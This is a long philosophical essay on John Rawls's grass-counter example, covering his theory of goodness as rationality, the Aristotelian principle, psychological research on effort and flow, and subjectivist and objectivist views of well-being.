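# Rawls's Grass-Counter: Whether a Life Plan Built on a Trivial End Can Be Rational and Good

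## The man who counts grass and the theory of the good he tests

The grass-counter is an imaginary man the American philosopher John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He has a gift for mathematics, but the only thing he enjoys is counting blades of grass. Rawls concluded that a life organised around counting grass is good for this man. The example, which Rawls called fanciful, fills less than a page of a long book about how a society should distribute rights, opportunities and income. Philosophers still argue over it, mostly because of what it implies about well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. If Rawls is right, someone can live well by doing something that looks pointless to everyone else.

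### The passage

The man appears in section 65 (pages 432–433 of the 1971 edition, 379–380 of the 1999 revised edition). His only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in places with a regular outline, such as a neatly mown lawn or a square in a park. In other respects he is clever and has rare abilities, and he makes his living by solving hard mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls admits that such a person would surprise us and that we would look for another explanation first. Perhaps the man is neurotic, acquired an aversion to human company early in life, and counts grass to avoid people. But if it is his nature to enjoy counting and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls argues that a rational plan for him will centre on counting, and that this is enough to make counting good for him.

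Each stipulation rules out an easy way to avoid the problem. The man's fees for mathematics show that he could do something more impressive, so nobody can attribute the counting to a lack of ability. They also mean that he supports himself. Because counting is his *only* pleasure, the mathematics is just a job to him. Since his condition will not change, advising him to see a therapist or take up the piano would not help. Rawls doesn't say, though, whether the man keeps his totals, whether he is lonely, or whether he has other aims that he pursues without enjoyment.

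Rawls's verdict is more careful than its reputation suggests. He first writes that the man's good is counting grass, then corrects himself and says that a plan giving counting "an especially prominent place" determines the man's good. The man also has to eat, sleep and pay his rent, and those things are good for him too, as parts of the plan.

Retellings tend to change the example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the character is a brilliant Harvard mathematician, a woman, who knows all her options and develops an overriding desire to count the grass on Harvard's lawns. (The entry also points readers to a 1944 article by W. T. Stace, "Interestingness".) Adding Harvard is harmless, but the shift from pleasure to desire matters more, since the man in the original passage enjoys his counting. People usually enjoy getting what they want, so pleasure and desire seldom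 separate in practice, but some theories of well-being are based on pleasure and others on desire.

### Why the theory is thin

Rawls argues that the right principles for a society are the ones that rational people would agree to in what he calls the original position, where nobody knows his own place in society or what he wants out of life. People in that position need some notion of what is worth having, or they would have no grounds for preferring one set of principles to another. But that notion can't already contain justice, because Rawls wants to derive the principles of justice from their choice, and his argument would be circular.

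Rawls gives the parties in the original position only a "thin theory" of the good, which is limited to the bare essentials and assumes no moral principles. Later in the book, after establishing the principles of justice, he moves to a full theory, which also covers the moral worth of persons and requires a rational plan to respect other people's just claims. Counting grass in a public park wrongs nobody, so the man's plan is still rational under the full theory.

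The thin theory's main purpose is to support a list of primary goods, which are rational to want whatever else one wants because people generally need them to frame and carry out any plan of life. Rawls lists liberty, opportunity, income, wealth and, perhaps most important, self-respect. The grass-counter, for example, needs income to buy free hours and liberty to spend them counting grass in a park. Anyone in the original position might turn out to be the grass-counter, so the parties cannot rely on an account of the good that works only for people with respectable ambitions.

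In his 1990 preface to the revised edition, Rawls called his original account of primary goods a serious weakness because it left unclear whether their status rested on human psychology alone or also on a moral ideal of the person. He settled on the moral ideal, defining primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens over a complete life. His later case for the list of primary goods therefore depends less on a neutral theory of what is rational to want. He still kept his verdict on the grass-counter in the revised text.

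### From a good watch to a good life

Rawls calls his account "goodness as rationality". Roughly, a thing is good if it has the properties that it is rational to want in a thing of its kind. He builds this definition in three stages, starting with objects and ending with lives.

A good watch has, to a higher degree than the average watch, the properties that it is rational to want in a watch, given what people use watches for. It keeps accurate time and isn't too heavy. This holds whoever owns the watch, because people's purposes with watches are similar enough to support a common standard. Calling something good in this sense doesn't imply moral approval. Rawls points out that one can call someone a good spy or a good assassin without approving of what they do.

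At the next stage of the theory, something is a good X *for a particular person* if it has the properties that it is rational for that person to want in an X, given his circumstances, abilities and plan of life. A four-digit hand-held clicker that is good for a doorman counting a crowd is a poor one for the grass-counter, because he will count past 9,999 in a morning.

The earlier stages take a person's aims as given, but people do have foolish aims. The final stage therefore requires that the person's plan of life, or the part of it that bears on the case, be rational. Once a plan meets that condition, Rawls judges what is good for the person by his aims and applies no further test to the aims themselves.

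Rawls takes from the philosopher Josiah Royce the idea that a person is a human life lived according to a plan. He pictures the plan as a hierarchy, with a few general and lasting aims at the top and details that the person fills in as he goes along. Even a decision to let things come as they may is a plan, which may or may not be rational. To be rational, a plan must be consistent with certain principles of rational choice. Several plans will usually meet this condition without any of them being better than the others, so a rational plan must also be the one among them that the person would choose with what Rawls calls full deliberative rationality.

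### The principles of rational choice

Rawls gives three main principles, and he intends the list of principles eventually to replace the word "rational" so that his theory does not tacitly rely on an undefined idea of reasonableness.

- *Effective means.* Achieve a given end at the least cost in means, or, with given means, achieve the end as fully as possible.
- *Inclusiveness.* Prefer a plan that achieves everything another plan would achieve and at least one further aim.
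- *Greater likelihood.* Where two plans have roughly the same aims, prefer the one that gives some of those aims a better chance and none of them a worse one.

In Rawls's example, a traveller who can do in Paris everything he wanted to do in Rome, and something else besides, should go to Paris. Rawls calls these three principles the counting principles because applying them mostly means counting the aims a plan would achieve, or estimating the chances of achieving them. A person can apply them without asking how strongly he wants each thing, let alone whether it is worth wanting.

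Inclusiveness is the principle most likely to count against the grass-counter's plan. Over a whole life, it favours plans that would give a person wider interests than he now has. Rawls considers the objection that a man misses nothing by never acquiring an interest. He answers that happiness depends partly on the proportion of one's aims that one achieves, which inclusive plans tend to raise. He adds that human beings have a higher-order desire for the more comprehensive plan. That desire is an aspect of the Aristotelian principle, his psychological claim that people enjoy using their trained abilities, and enjoy it more as the activity grows more complex.

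Counting plus chess would be a better plan than counting alone if the man could come to care about chess. The stipulations rule that out, or nearly so, because he will never enjoy chess and nobody can change that. He might still take up an aim that gives him no pleasure, such as learning Portuguese for the sake of an elderly relative, since nothing in the passage forbids it. The richer plan would then be counting plus Portuguese, with counting still central.

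### Deliberative rationality

The principles seldom single out one plan, so in the end the person has to choose. Rawls takes his account of the ideal choice from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, for whom a person's good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. Rawls applies this to whole plans. The person considers what it would be like to carry out each one, knowing all the relevant facts, making no errors of reasoning and having no illusions about what he really wants. The plan he would choose under those conditions is the objectively rational one for him, and it determines his real good.

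The test is hypothetical. Nobody deliberates like this, and Rawls doesn't ask anyone to. A person who does his best with the information he has follows a subjectively rational plan, and he has no reason to reproach himself if it turns out badly. It can even be rational to stop deliberating early, when more thought is unlikely to be worth the time and effort.

Some desires would not survive this kind of scrutiny. A mathematician who sets out to prove that π is algebraic has an impossible end, because π is transcendental, and he will drop it when he learns the truth. Other desires depend on false beliefs, come from accidental associations in childhood, or are overreactions to a period of deprivation. Rawls adds that a desire with an unhappy history may still fit well into a rational plan, and if it does, it is perfectly rational. So even if the grass-counter is neurotic, his plan is not automatically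 irrational. His neurosis would matter if he would lose interest in grass once he understood himself, or if treatment could open other pleasures to him.

### A week on the lawn

Rawls gives the man no timetable, so suppose he is awake for sixteen hours a day, or 112 hours a week. Meals, washing, shopping and the walk to the park take 22 hours. He needs £600 a week and earns £60 an hour doing mathematics for a client, so he works for 10 hours. That leaves 80 hours for counting grass, or 288,000 blades a week at one blade a second. Here is that week beside two alternatives.

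| Plan | Paid mathematics (hours) | Upkeep (hours) | Counting (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client paying £60 an hour | 10 | 22 | 80 |
| Client paying £75 an hour | 8 | 22 | 82 |
| Full-time mathematician at £60 an hour | 40 | 22 | 50 |

If a second client offers £75 an hour for problems that are no harder, he can cover his costs with eight hours' work, so by the principle of effective means he should switch. The other principles apply just as easily. If two rooms are equally cheap, but one is beside a park that stays open all winter and the other is beside a park that sometimes closes, he should choose the first by the principle of greater likelihood. If he also likes circular lawns, and one town has everything another has plus some circular lawns, he should choose the town with the circular lawns by the principle of inclusiveness.

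The full-time job is a better test. It would bring him £2,400 a week, colleagues and perhaps a reputation, but by stipulation he would enjoy none of these. Extra money is useful to him only to the extent that it buys him time to count grass, now or later. He might well save some, since Rawls holds that a rational person doesn't value later years less merely because they are later, and uses the earlier stages of life to prepare for happy later ones. It could be very sensible for him to work 15 hours a week in his thirties so that he can count undisturbed from sixty, but not to work 40 hours a week for the sake of a career. He has imagined both the professor's life and a life of counting grass in full detail, and he chooses to count grass.

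The same reasoning would apply if the man's end were playing the cello or nursing the sick, though the drawbacks would differ. Ends do have to pass some checks, as the π example shows, but these concern truth and feasibility. If the man counted because he thought his totals prevented earthquakes, that false belief would be a reason against his desire. A man who counts for the sake of counting, and has no illusions about it, passes every check without anyone having to ask whether counting is worth doing.

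The grass-counter may even be happy. For Rawls, a person is happy when a rational plan, drawn up in reasonably favourable conditions, is going well and he has good grounds for confidence that it will continue. His life need not be enviable, though. Rawls allows that the best plan open to someone may be bad by some ideal standard, and that a rational person would still not regret having followed it. So calling the plan good for the grass-counter means that it compares well with the other plans open to a man of his nature, even if he is unlucky to have that nature.

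### Why Rawls includes him

Rawls uses the man who counts grass only to test his definition of a person's good. He regards this definition as purely formal. A person's good is determined by the plan he would choose, but we can infer almost nothing from the definition alone about what people would choose. To derive the familiar human goods, such as friendship, meaningful work, knowledge and the enjoyment of beauty, Rawls adds general facts about human beings, including the Aristotelian principle. A critic could then object that the whole account fails if that principle is false.

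Rawls replies with the example of the grass-counter. The principle fails in this man's case, but we can still work out what is good for him by the same steps as for anybody else. Rawls believes that the definition would be satisfactory even if the principle failed for everyone. We would then lose the explanation of why people value the things they do.

This shows that the definition and the psychology are independent, but not that the verdict is correct. Rawls sounds a little reluctant when he writes that the definition "forces us to admit" it. He tests a moral theory by reflective equilibrium, which means checking whether its conclusions match our considered judgments and revising either when they conflict. A reader who feels sure that the man is wasting his life can therefore treat that conviction as evidence against the definition, by Rawls's own method. Rawls accepted the verdict anyway,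 presumably because nobody has ever met such a man and he thought the definition worked well for people as they are.

Section 83 contains a later passage that is in tension with Rawls's verdict on the grass-counter. There he discusses people who subordinate all their aims to a single end, such as wealth or political power. He concedes that this violates none of the counting principles, but thinks that it still strikes us as irrational, "or more likely as mad". This charge may not apply to the grass-counter, because Rawls's complaint is that one aim disfigures a self that has many, and the grass-counter may have few other aims to suppress. Still, Rawls plainly thought that something could be badly wrong with a life that violates none of his formal principles.

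### Three questions about the man

Later writers have asked whether the plan is good for him, whether it is rational, and whether there is something wrong with him. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one does not settle the others. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends may be acting rationally without doing what is best for himself. Someone born without a sense of smell has a defect, but he may plan sensibly and live very well.

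J. P. Griffin's entry *Happiness* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) discusses the two questions together. Griffin calls the counting a crazy aim and the desire behind it irrational, even though the man makes no logical error and accepts that the information is useless and interests nobody. He also doubts that fulfilling the desire would improve the man's life, except by sparing him the tension of a frustrated obsession. One could accept either claim without the other, for example by thinking the aim crazy but the man better off for achieving it.

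Donald Bruckner, in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, considers only whether satisfying a desire benefits the person who has it. He treats the grass-counter as the classic case of a quirky desire, alongside Elizabeth Anscombe's example of wanting a saucer of mud and Susan Wolf's of wanting to copy out *War and Peace* by hand. He observes that it is hard to believe that satisfying such desires makes anyone's life better when it is so hard to see what the person sees in the activity. Chris Heathwood, in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, uses "defective" for desires, including irrational and pointless ones, that critics think it is bad for a person to satisfy. This usage leaves open whether there is any defect in the grass-counter himself.

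What is good for the grass-counter is a question about well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from moral and aesthetic value. A gift to charity may be morally good whether or not it is good for the giver. Similarly, the grass-counter's hours in the park may be good for him even if they are of no use to anyone else.

Subjectivists about well-being hold that things are good for a person because of his own attitudes to them. The standard version is the desire theory, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he wants. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, counts Rawls among the early philosophical advocates of the version based on what a person would want if he were fully informed. Some who hold this version hope that full information would stop anybody from wanting to count grass. Heathwood finds it hard to see why it always must.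 He notes that those who assume it would may be tacitly removing desires for things that it isn't good to get, which a desire theorist can't do without giving up the theory. Hedonists, who measure a life by its pleasure and pain, can reach a favourable verdict more directly, since the man enjoys his counting.

Objectivists hold that at least some things are good or bad for a person regardless of his attitudes toward them. They often list knowledge, friendship and achievement as goods. Perfectionists among them explain such goods as the development of characteristic human capacities. An objectivist can grant that the grass-counter gets what he wants and enjoys it, and still think his life is going badly if it has no friends and no achievement beyond counting grass.

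## The Aristotelian principle and why the grass-counter is an exception to it

Most people who tried to live like the grass-counter would be bored within a day. Rawls explains this with the Aristotelian principle, which holds that "other things equal, human beings enjoy the exercise of their realized capacities", whether innate or trained. Rawls adds that the enjoyment grows as they develop a capacity further, and that it is greater for more complex capacities.

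According to the Aristotelian principle, people enjoy an activity more as they get better at it, and when they can do two activities equally well, they prefer the one that calls for more skills and finer distinctions. For example, someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess, and someone who knows algebra would rather study it than arithmetic.

Rawls calls the principle "Aristotelian" rather than "Aristotle's" because Aristotle never states it. But Rawls finds two of its ideas in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. One is that people take pleasure in simply using their faculties, as well as in satisfying a need such as hunger. The other is that exercising our natural powers is a leading human good.

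Rawls suggests that complex activities are enjoyable because they offer variety, surprise and room for ingenuity, and let people develop a personal style. Chess grandmasters have recognisable styles, for example, but it is hard to imagine anyone having a style at noughts and crosses. Rawls leaves open whether these features explain the principle or only spell out what it means.

### Chains, and why people stop climbing them

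Nobody has a good general measure of complexity, so Rawls relies on the clearest cases, which are chains of activities where each one uses all the skills of the one before it and adds more. For example, picking out a tune on the piano, playing it with an accompaniment and improvising the accompaniment form a chain. A person who does one activity in a chain tends to move up to the next.

A pianist can't use the principle to decide whether to take up gardening, since neither activity contains the other. There are indefinitely many chains, and several can start from the same activity. Which ones a person climbs depends on his talents and inclinations, and on what the people around him appreciate.

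Rawls argues that people eventually stop developing an ability because, although using a greater ability is more satisfying, acquiring it is also a greater strain. He gives no equations, but a simple model can illustrate the tradeoff. Let *a* be a person's level of ability, let his enjoyment be *ba*, and let the strain of reaching and keeping that level be *ca*²/2. He stops at *a* = *b*/*c*, where enjoyment minus strain is greatest. If *c* is 1 for two piano students, and *b* is 8 for one and 3 for the other, they will stop at levels 8 and 3. Rawls supposes that when a person's enjoyment grows slowly with skill (a low *b*), this is a sign of low innate ability.

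Time is also limited. People tie their shoelaces simply because they would rather spend the effort elsewhere, though Rawls remarks that a prisoner in a cell might well invent elaborate ways of doing such things. A rational person moves up each of his preferred chains of activities until no feasible change would improve his schedule.

Rawls also describes a "companion effect," in which we enjoy watching other people use well-trained abilities and want to be able to do the same. A child who enjoys hearing a good cellist, for example, may ask for lessons.

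The Aristotelian principle describes a tendency, which other motives can override. Someone may avoid a harder activity because he is afraid of failing at it in public. But Rawls thinks the tendency must be fairly strong for the principle to be useful, and he believes it is. He says that social institutions must make a large place for it, or people will find their culture dull and empty.

The chains place counting grass while hopping on one leg above counting grass alone, because it uses all the same skills and some further ones, yet hardly anyone would enjoy it more. A fair reply is that hopping adds no ingenuity or interesting surprises. But this suggests that people enjoy chess for its ingenuity and surprises, and that the number of skills an activity uses is only a rough guide to how much of these it offers.

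### A chain that starts with counting grass

Suppose the grass-counter starts on a 200-square-metre lawn with about 20,000 blades per square metre, or 4 million in all. Counting one blade a second for 80 hours a week, he needs almost 14 weeks to finish. By then new blades have come up and old ones have died, so his total doesn't describe the lawn on any particular day. Someone who wanted to know how much grass there was would soon look for a better method.

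| Step | What it adds | Counting time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every blade | Keeping an accurate tally | 1,111 hours | A total that is out of date |
| Count 50 small squares | Choosing squares at random and scaling up | 2.8 hours | About 4 million blades |
| Work out the error margin | Statistics | 2.8 hours | 4 million, give or take 220,000 |
| Recount the squares weekly and model growth | Measuring rates of change and fitting a model | 2.8 hours a week | How fast the lawn is thickening |

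The squares are ten centimetres on a side, so the lawn contains 20,000 of them. Suppose that the 50 in his sample average 200 blades each, with a standard deviation of 40. The standard error is then 40/√50, or about 5.7 blades, which gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11 blades per square, or 220,000 for the lawn. To halve that margin, he would have to count four times as many squares, which would take 11 hours. If he then finds that an average square loses 10 blades a week and gains 16, the number of blades is growing by 3 per cent a week, and he can start to study how rain and mowing affect that rate.

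The strain of learning would hardly stop him from climbing this chain, since the statistics are much easier than the problems he solves for a living. Rawls holds that the tendency to climb is stronger when a person has more unrealised capacity and finds the training less of a burden. So the principle predicts that a gifted mathematician who likes counting grass will soon be modelling its growth. If he does, he starts to look like an ecologist with narrow interests and no longer serves as a counterexample.

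But the man enjoys counting, and sampling is a way to avoid it. Counting 50 squares instead of the whole lawn would cut his counting from 1,111 hours to less than three. That would help someone who only wanted the answer, but he would lose almost all of the activity he enjoys. He could fill the spare time by counting more squares, but he might not care about the more precise estimate. He could therefore stay at the bottom of the chain without being lazy or slow to see the alternative.

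He might also stick to counting grass because he is afraid. On the neurotic version of the story, he counts grass to avoid people, and research on lawns would involve colleagues and conferences. He might have the usual taste for complex activities but a stronger fear of people. In that case he would only seem to break the Aristotelian principle, which allows for other motives to outweigh that taste.

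The grass-counter breaches the principle most clearly in his mathematics. He has already climbed a mathematical chain much higher than most people ever will, yet he enjoys none of it. In the simple model above, he combines great ability with a *b* of zero, although Rawls treats slow-growing pleasure as a sign of low ability. He wouldn't enjoy the problems even if he solved them for free, because it is his nature to enjoy nothing except counting. His fee therefore doesn't explain his lack of enjoyment, and psychologists dispute how far being paid spoils an activity.

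The grass-counter is therefore a real exception to the Aristotelian principle, however he does his counting. But the principle describes what people tend to enjoy, so one exception doesn't refute it, just as one man who dislikes sugar doesn't refute the claim that people like sweet things.

### Self-respect without an audience

The principle also matters to Rawls because of self-respect, which he discusses in section 67. Self-respect includes a person's conviction that his plan of life is worth carrying out and his confidence that he can carry it out. Without self-respect, nothing may seem worth doing, or he may lack the will to do what he values.

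Rawls thinks that two things support a person's conviction that their plan is worthwhile. One is having a rational plan, in particular one that satisfies the Aristotelian principle, because activities that don't use our abilities tend to seem dull. The other is being appreciated by people whom we esteem and whose company we enjoy. The companion effect connects the two, since other people tend to value what we do when it gives them pleasure or earns their admiration.

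The grass-counter has good reason to be confident that he can count grass. His plan is also rational, but it does not use his abilities, and nobody appreciates it. His clients may admire his mathematics, but he would gladly give up mathematics if he could pay the rent some other way.

This creates a difficulty for Rawls, who writes that we cannot go on believing our endeavours are worthwhile unless our associates appreciate them. If that applied to the grass-counter, he would eventually lose heart, and a plan that predictably ends in apathy is not very rational. Perhaps he could look for other people who count grass. Rawls says that a person normally needs only one association whose members affirm what he does, so a small group might be enough. But he would also have to enjoy their company, which he cannot do if counting is his only pleasure.

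It is more natural to call him an exception here as well. Rawls is generalising about people who get bored by simple activities and want others to think well of them. The grass-counter doesn't get bored by counting, and he may not care what anyone thinks. He also need not be ashamed of wasting his talent, because for Rawls a person's shame depends on his aims. People who never wanted to be musicians feel no shame about lacking musical ability, and the grass-counter never wanted to be a great mathematician.

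Rawls holds that, for the purposes of justice, citizens should not judge the relative value of one another's ways of life, so whatever the grass-counter lacks does not count against him politically. A council could not, for example, ban grass-counters from a park because it considers chess a worthier activity. Rawls applies the same reasoning to associations. Many may achieve little by the standards of high culture, but he regards the absolute level of achievement as irrelevant as long as the activities suit the people who take part in them.

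Rawls calls this "democracy in judging each other's aims". Oddly, in the sentence before that phrase, he mentions recognising the good of all activities that fulfil the Aristotelian principle and are compatible with justice. Counting grass doesn't fulfil the principle for this man, so on a strict reading the sentence leaves him out. Rawls was probably not thinking of him when he wrote it. The man has equal liberties as a citizen whether or not the sentence includes him.

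### The evidence Rawls had

Rawls argued that everyday life supports the Aristotelian principle, though he expected some readers to suspect that it was a philosopher's invention with little evidence behind it. He pointed out that children and animals play spontaneously, and that people elaborate their religions, practical pursuits and games almost without end. He added that natural selection must have favoured creatures of whom the principle is true. He also relied on the psychologist Robert White, who argued that people and animals have a drive to deal effectively with their surroundings, in addition to drives such as hunger.

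This evidence is suggestive but rather weak. Play shows that animals do things for their own sake, but not that they enjoy an activity more as it becomes more complex. Games may grow more intricate because a few enthusiasts run them. Natural selection would presumably also favour creatures that saved their energy.

Psychologists had been collecting evidence of that opposite tendency for decades. In 1943 Clark Hull formulated a "law of less work", which says that an animal that can get the same reward in two ways gradually learns to choose the less laborious one. This doesn't strictly contradict the Aristotelian principle, because Hull was concerned with means to a reward and Rawls with activities that people enjoy for their own sake. But it raises the question of whether people like using their minds or only like what they get by doing so.

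### Does thinking hard feel bad?

*The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) addressed part of that question with a meta-analysis of 170 studies, covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people. All the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. One item measures effort, or how hard they had to work, and another measures frustration, or how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt. On a 100-point scale, each extra point of effort went with 0.85 extra points of frustration on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96).

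If Rawls is right that people enjoy using trained abilities, effort might bother them less when they are doing what they trained for. David and colleagues compared tasks that matched people's skills, such as a flight simulation for fighter pilots, with tasks that didn't, such as finding the way around a virtual Paris station for people who rarely took trains. They also compared varied tasks, such as surgery, with repetitive ones, such as sorting stimuli about 2,900 times. Neither difference significantly affected how steeply frustration rose with effort. Of the 15 factors they tested, only the continent did, with a weaker link between effort and frustration in studies from Asia.

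These results fit poorly with the Aristotelian principle, but they don't refute it. David and colleagues tested whether variety and training weaken the link between effort and frustration, not whether people enjoy varied or familiar tasks more. Effort is also different from complexity. An expert can often do something complicated with less effort than a beginner needs for something simple, which may be one reason skill is enjoyable. Average frustration was only 34.6 out of 100, so most of these tasks weren't very frustrating.

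Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, argue that the questionnaire's effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensively people are thinking. They add that it is unclear whether the studies included any thinking that people had started of their own accord, where theories of intrinsic motivation predict that more effort goes with less negative feeling. The second point seems especially important here, since Rawls is mostly interested in what people do without being told to. David and colleagues had considered a similar objection, and replied that giving people more control over a task made no detectable difference. But control within a task, such as choosing a route in a driving simulator, is very different from having chosen the activity itself, as people do when they take up chess.

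David and colleagues ask why millions of people play chess if mental effort is unpleasant. They answer that players enjoy chess despite the effort because winning, improving and feeling competent outweigh it. This is close to the race that Rawls describes, in which satisfaction competes with strain. The two accounts differ mainly on where the strain comes from. Rawls attributes it mostly to learning and keeping up a skill, whereas David and colleagues hold that even a grandmaster finds the effort unpleasant every time he thinks hard about a move.

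### The effort paradox

People generally avoid effort, but some of them sometimes seem to seek it out. Psychologists call this broader puzzle the effort paradox. Evidence of avoidance comes from the N-back task, in which people watch a sequence of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) reports that people usually prefer versions with a lower N, and will give up money or accept physical pain to avoid the hardest ones.

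Researchers disagree about why mental effort feels unpleasant. One theory that Otto and colleagues review is that it feels unpleasant because the person could be using the same mental resources for something else. The grass-counter would be an extreme case. Counting should feel almost effortless to him because he has nothing better to do, while solving equations should feel like hard work, even if he can solve them easily, because he could be counting grass instead.

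The theory may be too simple, however. *When do we experience effort?* gives the example of someone who has to read a difficult book and is at first very aware that television would be easier. Half an hour later he is absorbed in the book and reading it no longer feels like an effort. Television is just as attractive as before, but he now enjoys the book more. Experiences like this make the Aristotelian principle plausible.

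Some people also choose effort when it doesn't pay. In the number-sorting experiment in *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of the participants kept exerting themselves when it brought no extra money. Some said they found the task interesting, and some didn't want to wait with nothing to do. They may also have wanted to impress the experimenter, so this is weak evidence that they enjoyed the effort itself.

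The taste for effort may be partly learned. In experiments reported by TU Dresden (2022), one group received higher rewards for difficult tasks than for easy ones, regardless of how well they solved them. When they could later choose the difficulty, they preferred harder tasks. The researchers concluded that a preference for easy tasks may come from a person's history of rewards and not from human nature. The same could be true of a preference for hard tasks, which is less favorable to Rawls because he calls the principle a deep psychological fact. The principle would still hold for people brought up in certain ways, but a different upbringing might weaken it.

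This makes the grass-counter look even stranger, because clients have paid him for years to do difficult mathematics and he has never come to enjoy it.

### Flow and the limits of skill

Research on flow fits the principle better. Flow is absorption in a challenging activity that one feels able to handle. *A Scoping Review of Flow Research* explains that the original theory required only that a person's skill match the challenge. Later versions required both to be high, which is closer to Rawls's principle, since a beginner playing checkers against another beginner faces a challenge that matches their skill but involves little complexity.

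Some data support the later versions. In *Optimal Experience and Personal Growth*, 134 Greek and 153 Italian participants rated their flow in different kinds of activity out of 5. Activities with high challenge and high skill averaged 3.98 for the Greeks and 3.93 for the Italians, while those with high challenge but low skill averaged 3.50 and 3.65. People seem to get more absorbed in hard activities when they are good at them, although the ratings were self-reported and the difference among the Italians was fairly small.

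The evidence is weaker for the claim that enjoyment keeps growing with skill. *Flow Experiences During Visuomotor Skill Acquisition* describes an experiment with a fast steering game that adjusted its difficulty to each player. Players reported a lot of flow, averaging 5.1 out of 7, but not reliably more as they improved over many sessions. Flow depended on the balance between skill and challenge, and hardly at all on the player's skill level. A steering game doesn't become richer in the way that chess does, so this may be a poor test of what happens when someone moves up a chain of activities. But the result still counts against Rawls's other claim, that people take more pleasure in an activity as they become more proficient at it.

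People probably enjoy a challenge that suits them, which may be enough to explain why they move on to harder things when the old challenge becomes too easy. They would then be keeping their enjoyment at the same level, rather than finding each step more enjoyable than the last. This explanation is weaker than Rawls's principle, but it predicts much of the same behaviour. It also leaves the grass-counter as an exception, unless he finds something difficult in counting. Keeping an accurate tally for 14 weeks is not easy, and a man who did it for the challenge would be less puzzling and more like a marathon runner.

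### Does the principle smuggle in perfectionism?

Another objection is that the principle is a value judgment presented as psychology. Rawls rejects perfectionism as a political principle, meaning that he doesn't want institutions to favour some ways of life because they are more excellent than others. People in the original position would be foolish to agree to a standard of excellence that could count against them, since any of them might turn out to be the grass-counter. Yet Rawls gives complex activities a special place in his account of human good, ties them to self-respect, and asks institutions to make room for them. A critic may suspect that he is ranking chess above checkers as the more excellent activity, while claiming only to describe what motivates people.

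Vinit Haksar pressed a broader version of this complaint in *Equality, Liberty, and Perfectionism* (1979), arguing that liberal theories such as Rawls's depend on perfectionist judgments that they officially reject. In *The Perfectionisms of John Rawls*, Sheppard (1998) warns readers not to confuse the Aristotelian principle, which is about people's enjoyment of complex activities, with a weak form of perfectionism that Rawls also describes as Aristotelian. The label for this perfectionism comes from the argument that Greek achievements in the arts and sciences justified Athenian slavery.

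The grass-counter case is the best reply to the objection that Rawls treats complex activities as better in themselves. If he did, he would have said that the man was missing something good, whether or not he could enjoy it. Instead, when the man's enjoyment doesn't fit the Aristotelian principle, Rawls judges the man's good by what he enjoys. Complexity matters in his theory only because people happen to like it. He also says that the evolutionary explanation of this liking doesn't justify it, and that the question of justifying it doesn't arise.

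The principle is also less snobbish than it sounds. It compares only activities on the same chain, so it can't be used to rank opera above football or mathematics above gardening. Rawls also applies it relative to each person's abilities, so a game that would bore a grandmaster may suit someone else.

A government that followed Rawls might support many of the same things as a perfectionist one, such as music lessons and chess clubs. But suppose research showed that the Aristotelian principle is wrong, and that people are just as happy with simple pastimes as with complex ones. A perfectionist could still fund music lessons on the ground that playing the violin is a finer activity than watching television. Rawls could no longer argue for funding them on the ground that people are happier with complex pastimes, and he would have to rethink what supports people's self-respect.

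Rawls might not have been greatly troubled by that in later life, when he came to base the primary goods on a moral ideal of the citizen. This citizen has the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, and an interest in developing both. Critics no longer have to look to the Aristotelian principle to find an ideal in the theory. But this is an ideal of citizenship, and the grass-counter can meet it, since he has a conception of the good, however peculiar, and can respect other people's claims to the park.

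## The view that the plan is good for him because it is what he wants

Suppose the grass-counter's sister persuades him to take a full-time chair in mathematics. He does the work superbly and wins prizes, but none of it means anything to him, and he has 30 fewer hours a week to count grass. Although she meant well, she does not seem to have done him any good.

In 1986, the American philosopher Peter Railton turned this idea into a general requirement. He argued that whatever is good in itself for a person must connect with something the person would find at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and aware. Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, quotes Railton's claim that a conception of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good might fail to engage him.

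Mathematics clearly fails the requirement. The grass-counter understands mathematics better than most of the people who want him to take it up, but it doesn't interest him. Apart from the money, then, the chair does him no good.

This doesn't yet show that counting grass is good for him. Bruckner separates the claim that a thing can be good for a person only if he cares about it from the claim that his caring about it creates at least a presumption that it is good for him. Someone could accept the first and reject the second by holding that a thing benefits a person only if he wants it and it is worth wanting. On this hybrid view, hardly anything the grass-counter could do would be good for him, because mathematics doesn't engage him and counting isn't worth wanting. A subjectivist can object that if he had to spend a week either on the lawn or under general anaesthetic, his sister would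 surely have some reason, for his sake, to prefer the lawn.

Objectivists say that friendship and knowledge are good for everyone. Heathwood also argues that a desire theorist can explain why they seem to be, since nearly everyone wants them. The two sides disagree only about the rare person who has no interest in them. Heathwood thinks it at least as plausible that such a person gains nothing from them as that he gains something. The grass-counter, whom critics use against the desire theory, is such a person, so objectivists also have to explain why friendship and knowledge would be good for him.

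Another argument starts from reasons for action. If a person only ever has reason to get what he wants, and he always has some reason to do what is in his interests, then his interests must lie in getting what he wants. But most people who think the grass-counter is wasting his life will reject the first premise.

### Good because he wants it

Subjectivists and objectivists often agree about what is good for someone but disagree about why. If a novelist longs to write a good novel, both can say that writing one would be good for her. In one version of the subjectivist's explanation, given by Kelley (2021) in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, a thing is good for a person if, only if, *because* and to the extent that he values it under the proper conditions. The seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza similarly wrote that we think things good because we desire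 them, rather than desiring them because we think them good.

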